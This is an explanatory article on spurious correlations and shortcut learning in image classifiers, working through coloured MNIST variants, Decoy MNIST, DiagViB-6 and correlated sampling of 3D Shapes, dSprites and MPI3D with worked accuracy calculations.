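# Spurious correlations in training data and what they do to learned representations: coloured MNIST, 3D Shapes and related benchmarks

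## What is a spurious correlation, and why study it with artificial images?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but should not be expected to hold where the model will be used. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can tell the animals apart fairly well from the background. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment in which the trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

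The cow half of the story has a basis in fact. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. For another seaside picture, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

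In this example, the label is the animal's name. The animal's shape is the core feature, the property that should determine the label. The background is the spurious feature, or cue, which is only correlated with the label in the training data.

### The example in numbers

Suppose that a training set holds 1,000 photographs, with 95% of them on the diagonal of a table of animal against background.

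| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 475 | 25 |
| Camel | 25 | 475 |

The 950 images on the diagonal are aligned examples, in which the background agrees with the label as it does in most of the training data. The other 50 are conflicting examples. A rule based only on the background, which labels every grass image "cow" and every sand image "camel", is right on every aligned image and wrong on every conflicting one, so its accuracy is the share of aligned images.

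| Images | Aligned | Conflicting | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, or a test set with the same mix | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Balanced test set, 250 images per cell | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Inverted test set | 50 | 950 | 5% |

A rule that classifies by the animal's shape scores the same on all three. The change from the top row to either of the others is a correlation shift, a change between training and test in the strength or direction of the correlation between two features.

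Real networks usually fall between the two rules. If a network has accuracy *a* on aligned images and *c* on conflicting ones, and *p* is the share of aligned images, its overall accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With *a* = 99% and *c* = 60%, it scores about 97% on a test set that resembles the training set, 79.5% on the balanced set and 62% on the inverted one. Because high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on conflicting images, researchers often compute accuracy separately for each combination of label and spurious feature and report the lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero on all three test sets because it misclassifies every cow on sand.

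Larger models still have this problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) measured worst-group accuracy for 194 public models that match images with text. On a test of hair colour in which gender is the only spurious cue, larger models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and worst-group accuracy. On UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car, the rank correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet, the usual test of object recognition, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

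*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests 15 models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 kinds of spurious correlation from real data sets. The best model answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. The benchmark was built starting from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so we can't infer much from the low score about how common such failures are, though it is good evidence that they exist.

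### Shortcuts and how training permits them

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the network so as to minimise the average error over all the training images pooled together:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the network's prediction for image *i*, *y*ᵢ the correct label and ℓ a measure of the error. Neither shape nor background appears in this formula. A network that goes by the background already gets 950 of the 1,000 images right. As for the rest, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, note that a network with very many parameters may memorise the exceptions instead of learning the relevant feature.

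The background rule is a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and fails when the correlation changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Only some of all possible rules fit the training images, and those that then fail on new images from the same source have overfitted. The rules that work on both sets of images include shortcuts, which fail on data that differ systematically from the training data, and the intended solution, which still works on such data.

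They built a small experiment to show the difference. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A plain three-layer network learned to classify them and did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Tests on images from the same source could not have distinguished these rules. The outcome also depended on the kind of network. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it could not have used the location shortcut.

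The usual random split of one collection of photographs into training and test parts therefore cannot expose a shortcut, because the correlation holds in the same 95% of pictures in both parts. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed keeping the data in separate environments, each collected or generated under one setting of the correlation. In their example, cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one environment and 90% of those from another, perhaps because the photographers worked in different countries. The link between cows and grass is strong in both environments, but its strength differs, which is a sign that the link is unreliable, and pooling the pictures hides this difference.

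A small regression in the same paper makes the point exactly. Let *X*₁ have variance σ², let *Y* be *X*₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let *X*₂ be *Y* plus noise of variance 1. So *X*₁ is a cause of *Y* and *X*₂ is a consequence of it. Someone who predicts *Y* from both by least squares obtains the weights

1/(σ² + 1) for *X*₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for *X*₂.

In an environment with σ² = 10, the weights on *X*₁ and *X*₂ are about 0.09 and 0.91; with σ² = 20, they are 0.05 and 0.95. Ordinary fitting relies almost entirely on the consequence, *X*₂, because it is the less noisy predictor in both environments. But the weights change between environments, and the prediction goes badly wrong if anything disturbs *X*₂. A regression on *X*₁ alone has a weight of 1 in every environment.

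### Several meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians used the word "spurious" long before machine learning researchers did, and the researchers define it in different ways. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, start from the statistical meaning, a correlation that does not imply causation. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Geirhos and colleagues judge a rule by what its designer intended, but concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

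The three meanings agree for cows on grass, but they can differ in other cases. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the association is stable and could be useful for forecasting. It is therefore spurious in the causal sense but not by the test of stability. Bell and Wang also counted the justifications for the word "spurious" in 287 machine-learning papers. Failure to generalise came up in 44% of them, irrelevance to the task in 36%, harm in 28%, difference from human judgement in 18% and causation in only 4%, with some papers counted more than once.

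Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. Such a correlation is world-induced if it exists outside the data set, as with water birds, which spend more time near water than land birds do. It is sampling-induced if it arises from the way people gathered the data, for instance if a photographer's signature happened to appear only on the pictures of water birds. Because the definition depends on the task, changing the task can reverse the roles of the features. For someone who wants to classify birds by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction.

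Here a "spurious" correlation is an unstable one, which holds in the training data but which we don't expect to hold when the model is used. The core feature is the one the designer intends the model to use. A correlation of any strength can be spurious. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that occurs with more than one label, which excludes perfect correlations, but Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation of exactly 1 can be spurious too. They are right, because a training set in which every cow stands on grass is the worst case of the problem.

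Bell and Wang raise a harder objection to the test of stability. Researchers rarely say which other data a correlation should generalise to, and any correlation fails under some conceivable conditions. This is a real difficulty with photographs from the open world. In an artificial benchmark, the researcher chooses the test distribution and can state it exactly, so the objection applies mainly to using benchmark results to draw conclusions about anything else.

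### A wrong prediction or a merged representation

A neural network turns an image into a vector of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer computes the prediction from that vector alone. A spurious correlation can therefore cause two different failures, which accounts of the problem often conflate. The last layer may use the wrong feature even though the representation contains the right one, or the representation may no longer keep the two features separate.

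A simple model shows the difference. Let *s* be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let *b* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Here are three representations a network might form.

| Image | (*s*, *b*) | (*s* + *b*, *s* − *b*) | *s* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Cow on sand | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Camel on grass | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | 0 |
| Camel on sand | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | −2 |

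The representation (*s*, *b*) is disentangled because animal and background each have a separate dimension. A classifier on top of it may still use only *b* and label every cow on sand a camel. Fixing this takes little computation, because one can keep the representation and fit only a new last layer on balanced images.

In (*s* + *b*, *s* − *b*) each number depends on both properties, so the representation is entangled if every factor must have its own coordinate. Nothing has gone missing, however. Adding the two numbers gives back the animal and subtracting them gives back the background. (A looser definition of disentanglement, which accepts any separate direction or subspace in place of a coordinate, would let this representation pass.)

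A classifier given only the single number *s* + *b* cannot separate a cow on sand from a camel on grass, because both become 0. Yet this number is a very compact summary of the training set, since it correctly identifies both the animal and the background in all 950 aligned images. A network trained without labels, only to compress and reconstruct images, could also merge the two properties in this way.

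Researchers commonly use a linear probe to find out what a representation contains. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its representations, and check whether the classifier can recover a property such as the animal. The result depends heavily on which images they use for this test. On images with the 95% mix, a probe on *s* + *b* identifies the animal 97.5% of the time, because it gets every aligned image and half of the conflicting ones right. A probe on a representation of the background alone would still score 95%. On balanced images, the two probes would score 75% and 50% respectively.

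A spurious correlation can remain even when a training set has equal numbers of images with and without a property. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes trained on such sets often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the property. A high probe score therefore shows that the property can be predicted from the representation, but not that the network represents it separately.

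### What artificial images add

It is hard to establish any of this with photographs. Beery and colleagues tried to control the conditions by using camera traps, automatic cameras that stay in one place and photograph passing animals. Their classifier had an error rate of 19% at locations it had seen in training and 41% at new ones. When the researchers cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, the error still rose from 8% at familiar locations to nearly 20% at new ones. A new location can differ in lighting, vegetation and camera equipment as well as background, and we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed.

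Photographs seldom come with labels for all these properties, and researchers cannot go back and change just one of them. *PUG* (2023), which introduces image sets made with a video-game engine, gives viewpoint and time of day as examples of properties that are hard to change in a photograph. Even in collections that sort objects by their surroundings, each picture has a different background and often a different example of the object, so either could explain a model's failure.

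The lack of labels also limits the remedies. Steinmann and colleagues divide methods for detecting shortcuts into four groups: those that examine a model's performance, those that alter the input and check whether the prediction changes, those that analyse explanations of the model's decisions, and those that estimate causal effects. Mitigation methods act on the data set, on the model or at prediction time. Many of them require someone to know the shortcut already, and testing whether any of them works requires data sets with documented shortcuts.

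An artificial image set supplies that record because a program makes each image from a list of settings. Each independent setting, such as object size or wall colour, is called a factor of variation. One image set in *PUG* contains all 215,040 combinations of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. If a network recognises the elephant on a road but fails on the same elephant in a museum, with every other setting unchanged, the background caused the failure. Coloured MNIST (tinted handwritten digits) and 3D Shapes (simple rendered scenes) give the same kind of control with much plainer pictures.

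Researchers who control each image can also control the correlation. They can set it to 95%, 100% or zero, train a network at each setting, and test it on the combinations missing from training. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built this way with six factors: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. The classes of these factors allow 54,000 combinations. In one training set the digit 2 is always blue, while 3 and 4 each appear in both red and green. Colour is enough to identify a 2 but not to tell a 3 from a 4, so using shape helps the network during training. Test images of a red 2 then show whether the network also uses shape to recognise that digit.

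Artificial images are less realistic, and their design is somewhat arbitrary. Whoever writes the program decides, for example, how different the reds are from the blues. Eulig and colleagues chose the classes within each factor by intuition, and they caution that their results therefore do not show whether, say, hue is generally a stronger shortcut than texture. They also do not claim that success on their benchmark proves that a model will generalise to real photographs. They regard the test as necessary but not sufficient: a good vision model should be able to identify a digit's shape whatever its colour, and one that cannot has a defect that more realistic images might only make harder to find.

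## How is coloured MNIST built, and how do networks fail on it?

MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which researchers have used since the 1990s to test image classifiers. Even simple networks classify the digits almost perfectly. MNIST's makers also shuffled the images so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. So if a researcher adds colour and accuracy is then much lower on the test set than on the training set, the colour is almost certainly responsible.

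Several different tasks are called "coloured MNIST". The best known, which Arjovsky and colleagues published in 2019, has only two classes and, unusually, a large share of deliberately wrong labels.

### The 2019 recipe

The network must classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers prepare each image in four steps.

1. They give it a preliminary label, 0 for a low digit and 1 for a high one.
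2. They flip this label with a probability of 0.25. The result is the final label, which counts as the correct answer both in training and in the test.
3. They copy the final label and flip the copy with a probability *p* to obtain a colour number. The value of *p* is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test.
4. They tint the image red if the colour number is 1 and green if it is 0.

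A handwritten 3, for example, has a preliminary label of 0, and three times out of four its final label is also 0. The image then has an 80% chance of being green in the first environment and a 90% chance in the second, but only a 10% chance in the test, where it is usually red. The rest of the time, step 2 changes the label to 1, so the answer counted as correct for this 3 is "high", and in training the image is usually red.

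Only the link between colour and label changes across environments. The digit shapes, the proportion of each label and the 25% label-flip rate stay the same.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained plain networks without convolutions on the two training environments and averaged the results over ten runs.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Their invariant method | 70.8% | 66.9% |
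| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect rule based on the digit alone | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ordinary network scored 17.1% in the test, far below the roughly 50% that a network which hadn't learned the digits would get by guessing. It scored so low because it had learned to rely on colour, which usually indicates the wrong label in the test.

The greyscale network is a control because its input has no colour. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a network that grouped every digit correctly would be expected to score only 75%, and the greyscale network scores 73.0%. If a network assigns a fraction *r* of the digits to the right group, its expected accuracy is 0.75*r* + 0.25(1 − *r*), so 73.0% corresponds to *r* = 96%. A network can therefore learn to tell low digits from high ones despite the flipped labels.

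The invariant method looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is best in both training environments. Its accuracy of 66.9% is much closer to the ceiling of 75% than to the result of ordinary training, but the network still relied partly on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues report that its outputs still related to the label somewhat differently in different environments, and they suspect there were too few images with extreme outputs to correct this.

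### Why colour is the better rule in training

We can see why ordinary training fails by counting images. Suppose the pooled training set holds 10,000 images, half from each environment. The colour then agrees with the final label in 85% of them (the average of 80% and 90%), and the digit agrees in 75%. The two kinds of flip are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities. The last column gives the same count for 10,000 test images.

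| Label suggested by the digit | Label suggested by the colour | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6,375 | 750 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,125 | 250 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 375 | 2,250 |

When digit and colour suggest the same label, the best guess is that label. They disagree in 1,125 + 2,125 = 3,250 training images, and the colour is right in 2,125 of these, or 65%, so the best guess is then the label that the colour suggests. The most accurate rule on the training data is therefore to always follow the colour. This rule scores 85% in training and 10% in the test.

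Training on only one of the environments would not help. When colour and digit shape point to different labels, colour matches the recorded label 57% of the time in the first environment, where its link with the label is weaker, and 75% of the time in the second.

Ordinary training can fail on this task without any weakness in the network. Even a learner with unlimited data and no preference for colours over shapes would rely on colour if it were trained only to maximise accuracy on the pooled images. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately made the label more strongly correlated with the colour than with the digit, so that any method that only minimises training error would tend to use the colour. The only evidence against relying on colour is that its agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90% between the environments, while the digit's agreement stays at 75%. Pooling the images hides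 this difference, as it does for the cows on grass.

The researchers choose the colour after flipping the label, so the colour carries information about the flip that the shape of the digit can't provide. If they had chosen it from the preliminary label, with the same flip rates, the colour would agree with the final label in only 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of the training images, fewer than the digit does, and the best rule would predict the label from the digit. The actual recipe has the same structure as the small regression in the previous section, with the digit as the cause of the label and the colour as its less noisy consequence.

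The digit is still useful in training. When the digit and colour suggest the same label, that label is right 94% of the time, but when they disagree, the label suggested by the colour is right only 65% of the time. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises unjustified confidence as well as wrong answers. The best possible probabilities from colour alone give an average cross-entropy of 0.42 on the training data, and using the digit as well lowers it to 0.35. A network can therefore lower its cross-entropy by learning both features, even though the best final answer always follows the colour.

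### What the 87.4% and the 17.1% tell us

The measured training accuracy, 87.4%, is higher than the 85% that the best rule achieves. Step 2 flips labels at random, and so does step 3 with colours, so nothing else about an image can help to predict its label. With tens of thousands of images, chance would move the figure by only a fraction of a point. The network must therefore have fitted some of the noise, by memorising the labels of particular training images that the colour rule gets wrong. (The 85% assumes environments of equal size. To reach 87.4% without memorising, about three quarters of the images would have to come from the second environment.)

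The test accuracy is also higher than the colour rule allows, 17.1% instead of 10%. If a network follows the digit in a fraction *q* of the disagreements, and otherwise follows the colour, its expected test accuracy is

10% + 65% × *q*,

since the digit is right in 67.5% of all test images and wrong in 2.5% when the two disagree. The measured accuracy gives *q* ≈ 0.11, so the network behaved roughly as if it followed the digit in one disagreement out of nine. Memorising may be part of the reason. The colour rule gets 1,500 of the 10,000 training images wrong, and in 1,125 of these the digit suggests the right label. A network that fits such images, and treats similar-looking ones in the same way, will sometimes side with the digit.

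This task is well suited to testing whether a method can use the differences between environments, and researchers still use it for that. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, for example, tested their method on it before moving to photographs. It is a poor test of whether networks are biased towards colour, because they have to use colour to minimise the training error.

### Ten digits and ten colours

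Other versions of coloured MNIST remove the label noise. Kim, Bahng, Nam and their respective colleagues introduced several in 2019 and 2020. They have ten classes, one for each digit. Each digit is paired with a colour and has that colour in, say, 95% to 99.5% of its training images. The rest have one of the other colours.

If 99% of the training images are aligned, a rule based on colour now gets 99% of them right, but a rule based on the digit gets all of them right except a few illegible ones. The digit rule is therefore the best rule for the training data and also works on the test data, so minimising the training error should in principle lead to it.

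The two kinds of task are special cases of one condition. Let η be the share of flipped labels and ρ the share of training images in which the colour agrees with the final label. The digit is right in a fraction 1 − η of the images, so colour is the better rule exactly when

ρ > 1 − η.

In the 2019 task, colour predicts the training label with accuracy 0.85, while the digit predicts it with accuracy 0.75. Without label noise, the digit's accuracy, 1 − η, would be 1, and colour could match it only if it were perfectly correlated with the label. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related point in the imaginary dialogue between two students that closes their paper. One student argues that ordinary training has better prospects when some rule makes no errors in any environment, because it is then reasonable to look for a rule with no training error.

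Networks still fail in practice. *Bias In, Bias Out* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) trained a convolutional network in the ordinary way on BiasedMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds, and tested it on images in which colour and digit are uncorrelated. Each setting was run three times.

| Aligned training images | Test accuracy | Implied accuracy on conflicting test images |
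|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9% | 88% |
| 99.5% | 75.1% | 72% |
| 99.7% | 66.1% | 62% |

The last column is calculated from their figures. If all ten colours are equally common in the test, a tenth of the images have their digit's usual colour by chance. Assuming the network gets all of these right, its accuracy on the others is (*A* − 0.1)/0.9, where *A* is the overall test accuracy.

A network that relied on colour alone would get none of the conflicting images right. This one got between 62% and 88% of them right, so it had learned a good deal about the digits, but colour still caused many errors, and more as conflicting images became rarer in training. In a training set of 60,000 images, the size of MNIST's, 600 conflict at the 99% setting and 180 at the 99.7% setting. If these are spread evenly over the 90 possible combinations of a digit with a colour other than its own, each combination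 occurs about seven times at 99% and twice at 99.7%, while each usual combination occurs nearly 6,000 times.

A network that follows the colour and memorises the few hundred exceptions can reach the same training error as one that uses the digit everywhere. Which of the two solutions a network learns must therefore depend on something other than the training error, such as a tendency to learn easy cues first.

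The strength of the correlation is therefore a poor predictor of how badly a network will fail. In the 2019 task, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images, and test accuracy is 17.1%. In the hardest BiasedMNIST setting, colour agrees with the label in 99.7% of the training images, yet test accuracy is 66.1%. The difference in label noise is enough to make colour the best rule in the 2019 task but not in BiasedMNIST. The 2019 test set also reverses the correlation, whereas the BiasedMNIST test set removes it.

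These data sets share a name despite their differences. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, also use a data set called Colored MNIST, but with a training correlation of 0.95, and their illustration pairs the single digit 1 with red. To audit the trained networks, they prepared three sets of held-out images: one with the training correlation, one without it, and one in which the colours go with different digits.

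### Patches, adjustable backgrounds and two colours

Decoy MNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, adds a small grey patch to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training set, the shade of the patch corresponds exactly to the digit, while in the test set the two are unrelated. The training set has no conflicting images, so the digit and the patch both predict the label perfectly, and nothing in it favours one over the other.

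In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer on these images. Ordinary training gave an average test accuracy of 63.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 22.4%. A rule based on the patch alone would average about 10%, so the network must have used the digit considerably, even though it didn't need to. When they marked the patch as irrelevant and penalised the network for being sensitive to it, their best method reached 97.0% on average and 94.7% in the worst group. The digits were therefore readable, but the patch had kept the network from learning to read them reliably under ordinary training.

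SpuCoMNIST, which combines MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds, makes several of these design choices adjustable. The documentation of SpuCo, the package that provides it, lists five settings. Users can group the digits into classes, such as five classes of two digits each. They can also change the magnitude and variance of the background cue. Increasing the magnitude makes the cue easier to learn, while increasing the variance makes it harder. The last two settings are the proportion of images with wrong labels and the proportion with corrupted digits.

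The first three settings change the task itself and how easy the cue is to learn, while the two kinds of noise change how well the digit predicts the label. A researcher can therefore move gradually from a task like BiasedMNIST towards one like that of 2019. Label noise makes colour the better rule only if the colours follow the noisy labels rather than the original ones, as the calculation with the alternative recipe showed.

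In Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right halves of the background have separate colours, and each colour is correlated with the digit. De Moura Matos and colleagues report the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network for each of the four possible cases.

| Left colour | Right colour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0% |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.2% |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 30.3% |
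| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2% |

The network is nearly perfect when the left colour is aligned and usually wrong when it conflicts, which the average accuracy of 58.2% does not show. The right colour also has an influence. When the left colour conflicts, accuracy is 30.3% if the right colour is aligned and 5.2% if it conflicts too.

A second set of figures from the same comparison shows why two cues are useful. LfF, a training method meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, scored 4.7% when only the right colour conflicted and 98.6% when only the left one did. The network had switched from relying on the left colour to relying on the right. With a single coloured background, one could easily have concluded that LfF had removed the reliance on colour.

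### A version with angles instead of classes

In all these tasks an answer is either right or wrong. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) study regression, where the network predicts a number and can be wrong by a little or a lot. In their ColoredRotatedMNIST, the network predicts the angle by which a digit has been rotated. The background colour is the spurious feature, because in training each colour appears mostly with one range of angles and rarely with the others.

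To find out what difference this makes, they built two tasks with the same three background colours and the same training distribution for each colour. The network had to name a digit from 1 to 9 in one task and estimate the rotation of a 2 in the other. Both test sets contained all combinations of colour and answer in equal numbers.

In the classification task, the network's errors on unusual combinations of digit and colour were close to all-or-nothing. It made no difference which digit was shown, as long as it was outside the group that usually went with the colour. In the regression task, the error grew smoothly as the angle moved further from the usual range for the colour. This makes sense because neighbouring angles look alike, so what a network learns about one can help with the next, whereas 4 and 5 are no closer as class labels than 4 and 9.

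The number of training images for a combination of colour and angle did not fully determine the error either, since some combinations with few images had low errors and others had very high ones. Counting conflicting images, as we did for BiasedMNIST, is therefore less informative here, because an angle with hardly any images may still have neighbouring angles with many.

### Comparing the scores

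To interpret a raw test accuracy on one of the classification tasks, we need to compare it with the accuracy of a rule that uses only the cue and that of a rule that uses only the digit. The last column below places ordinary training on a scale where 0% is the cue-only rule's accuracy and 100% is the digit-only rule's. For Multi-Color MNIST, the cue is the left colour, and a rule that uses only this colour would average 50% over the four cases.

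| Task | Cue-only rule | Digit-only rule | Ordinary training | Position between the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 coloured MNIST | 10% | 75% | 17.1% | 11% |
| BiasedMNIST, 99% aligned | 10% | 100% | 88.9% | 88% |
| BiasedMNIST, 99.7% aligned | 10% | 100% | 66.1% | 62% |
| Decoy MNIST | 10% | 100% | 63.9% | 60% |
| Multi-Color MNIST | 50% | 100% | 58.2% | 16% |

Although the raw accuracies in the last two rows are similar, 58.2% is only a little better than a network would score by following one colour, while 63.9% is far better than it would score by following the patch. Even the adjusted figures don't rank the cues by how readily networks rely on them. The BiasedMNIST results come from a convolutional network and the others from plain ones, and the type of network can affect whether it is able to use a given shortcut at all. A network that follows the cue can also have the same average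 accuracy as one that has just learned to read the digits badly.

An accuracy of 70% on coloured MNIST could thus be a good or a bad result, depending on the version. It is close to the best that any digit-only rule can do on the 2019 task, but almost 19 points below what ordinary training achieves on BiasedMNIST with 99% aligned images.

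## How are 3D Shapes and similar image sets given a spurious correlation?

Coloured MNIST adds known cues to handwritten digits, but nobody has set or recorded the handwriting's other properties, such as slant and thickness. 3D Shapes, which Burgess and Kim released in 2018, contains 480,000 program-generated images, each showing one object in a plain room. Six factors of variation completely determine each image, and the set includes every combination of their values.

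dSprites, from 2017, follows the same plan with flat white shapes (a square, an ellipse or a heart) on a black background. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, list the values for both sets.

| Factor in 3D Shapes | Values | Factor in dSprites | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | 10 | Colour | 1 |
| Wall colour | 10 | Shape | 3 |
| Object colour | 10 | Size | 6 |
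| Object size | 8 | Rotation | 40 |
| Object shape | 4 | Horizontal position | 32 |
| Orientation | 15 | Vertical position | 32 |
| **All combinations** | **480,000** | **All combinations** | **737,280** |

MPI3D, which Gondal and colleagues introduced in 2019, shows an object on a robotic arm. Its factors are the object's colour, shape and size, two settings for its position, the background colour and the camera height. The dataset has rendered and photographed versions, so researchers can compare the same settings in simulated and real images.

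Researchers have mostly used these sets to test whether a network can learn a disentangled representation, and in the complete sets no factor predicts any other. In 3D Shapes, for example, each wall colour appears in 48,000 images, 12,000 for each of the four shapes. A researcher can therefore make a confounded training set, in which some factors are correlated, by choosing which existing images to draw and how often, without rendering new ones. The images left out are still available for testing.

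The sets have no fixed task, so the researcher also chooses the label, which determines the core feature. The label can be one factor, such as the object's shape, or combine several. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3D Shapes images with varying degrees of correlation between the factors, and calculated each label as a weighted sum of a few factors plus noise. Any factor with zero weight is then a possible spurious cue.

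### Weighting pairs of values

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, made some pairs of factor values more likely than others. The formula is easiest to read in the version that Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) use in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. Rescale each factor so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and let *d* be the difference between the two rescaled values. The probability of drawing a pair is then

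*p* ∝ exp(−*d*²/(2σ²)).

This is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on the diagonal where the two values match. A smaller σ gives a narrower curve and so a stronger correlation.

Size and orientation, for example, have 8 × 15 = 120 possible pairs. The smallest object at the lowest orientation has *d* = 0, as does the largest object at the highest orientation. The smallest object at the highest orientation has *d* = 1. With σ = 0.2, this pair is exp(−12.5) ≈ 0.000004 times as likely to be drawn as a pair with *d* = 0. With σ = 0.7, it is about 36% as likely. To build the training set, the program draws one of the 120 pairs according to these weights, draws values for the other four factors uniformly, and retrieves the image with those six values.

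The table gives the same comparison for several values of σ, along with the correlation coefficient between size and orientation that results from the formula.

| σ | Likelihood at half the range apart, relative to a match | Likelihood at opposite extremes, relative to a match | Correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 in a million | practically zero | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 4 in a million | 0.81 |
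| 0.4 | 46% | 4.4% | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 77% | 36% | 0.19 |
| ∞ (no correlation) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Träuble and colleagues applied the last four settings to size and orientation in 3D Shapes, to rotation and horizontal position in dSprites, and to the two arm movements in MPI3D. They studied what networks trained without labels learn from such data, which a later section covers.

Unusual combinations are rare under this scheme, but how many appear depends on the length of training. Roth and colleagues train each network for 300,000 steps of 64 images each, or 19.2 million draws. In a run of that length with σ = 0.2, the smallest object would appear at the highest orientation about 1.5 times on average, while each exactly matching pair would appear about 410,000 times. Träuble and colleagues call the probability of such opposite extremes numerically zero, which is a good enough approximation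 for most purposes.

The weights also change how common each value is. The smallest and largest sizes lie at the ends of the diagonal, so fewer orientations are close to them. At σ = 0.2, each makes up 8.6% of the draws, compared with 14.9% for each of the two middle sizes and 12.5% for every size in the complete set. If a network does badly on the smallest objects, their rarity may be part of the reason, separately from the correlation.

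Distance along a diagonal makes sense for sizes and angles, but less so for colours. Träuble and colleagues also made two training sets in which the object's colour is correlated with its size or orientation, and they acknowledge that colours have no natural order. Hues form a circle, so the first and last of the ten colours are similar, but the formula places them as far apart as possible. The four shapes have no natural order either.

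The scaling constant in the original formula appears to be inverted, which matters to anyone reimplementing it. Träuble and colleagues print the formula for the unscaled values *c*₁ and *c*₂, with the exponent −(*c*₁ − α*c*₂)²/(2σ²) and α equal to the maximum of *c*₂ divided by the maximum of *c*₁. If *c*₁ is size, numbered 0 to 7, and *c*₂ is orientation, numbered 0 to 14, then α = 2 and the most likely pairs are those in which the size number is twice the orientation number. The largest size would go with an orientation of 3.5, a quarter of the way along its range, and higher orientations would have no matching size. Swapping the two factors gives the same line. For the line to run diagonally from corner to corner, α would have to be the inverse, 0.5.

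Their released code should show which version they ran. The question doesn't arise for two factors with the same number of values, such as wall and floor colour, because α is then 1. Roth and colleagues avoid it by rescaling the factors first.

### Keeping only the diagonal, or removing combinations

A stricter design keeps only the diagonal, meaning the images in which every correlated factor has the value assigned to that class. Suppose there are four classes, each with its own shape, wall colour and size, while the floor colour, object colour and orientation vary freely. The training set then contains 4 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 6,000 images, which cover only 4 of the 64 possible combinations of the chosen shapes, wall colours and sizes.

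As with the digit and the patch in Decoy MNIST, all three factors predict the label perfectly, so only test images that combine them differently can show which one the network uses. For example, a researcher can show the network an object with the shape of class 1 and the size of class 3 in front of a wall with the colour of class 2. If the network answers "2", it has relied on wall colour. The next section discusses which factors networks prefer when several are equally predictive.

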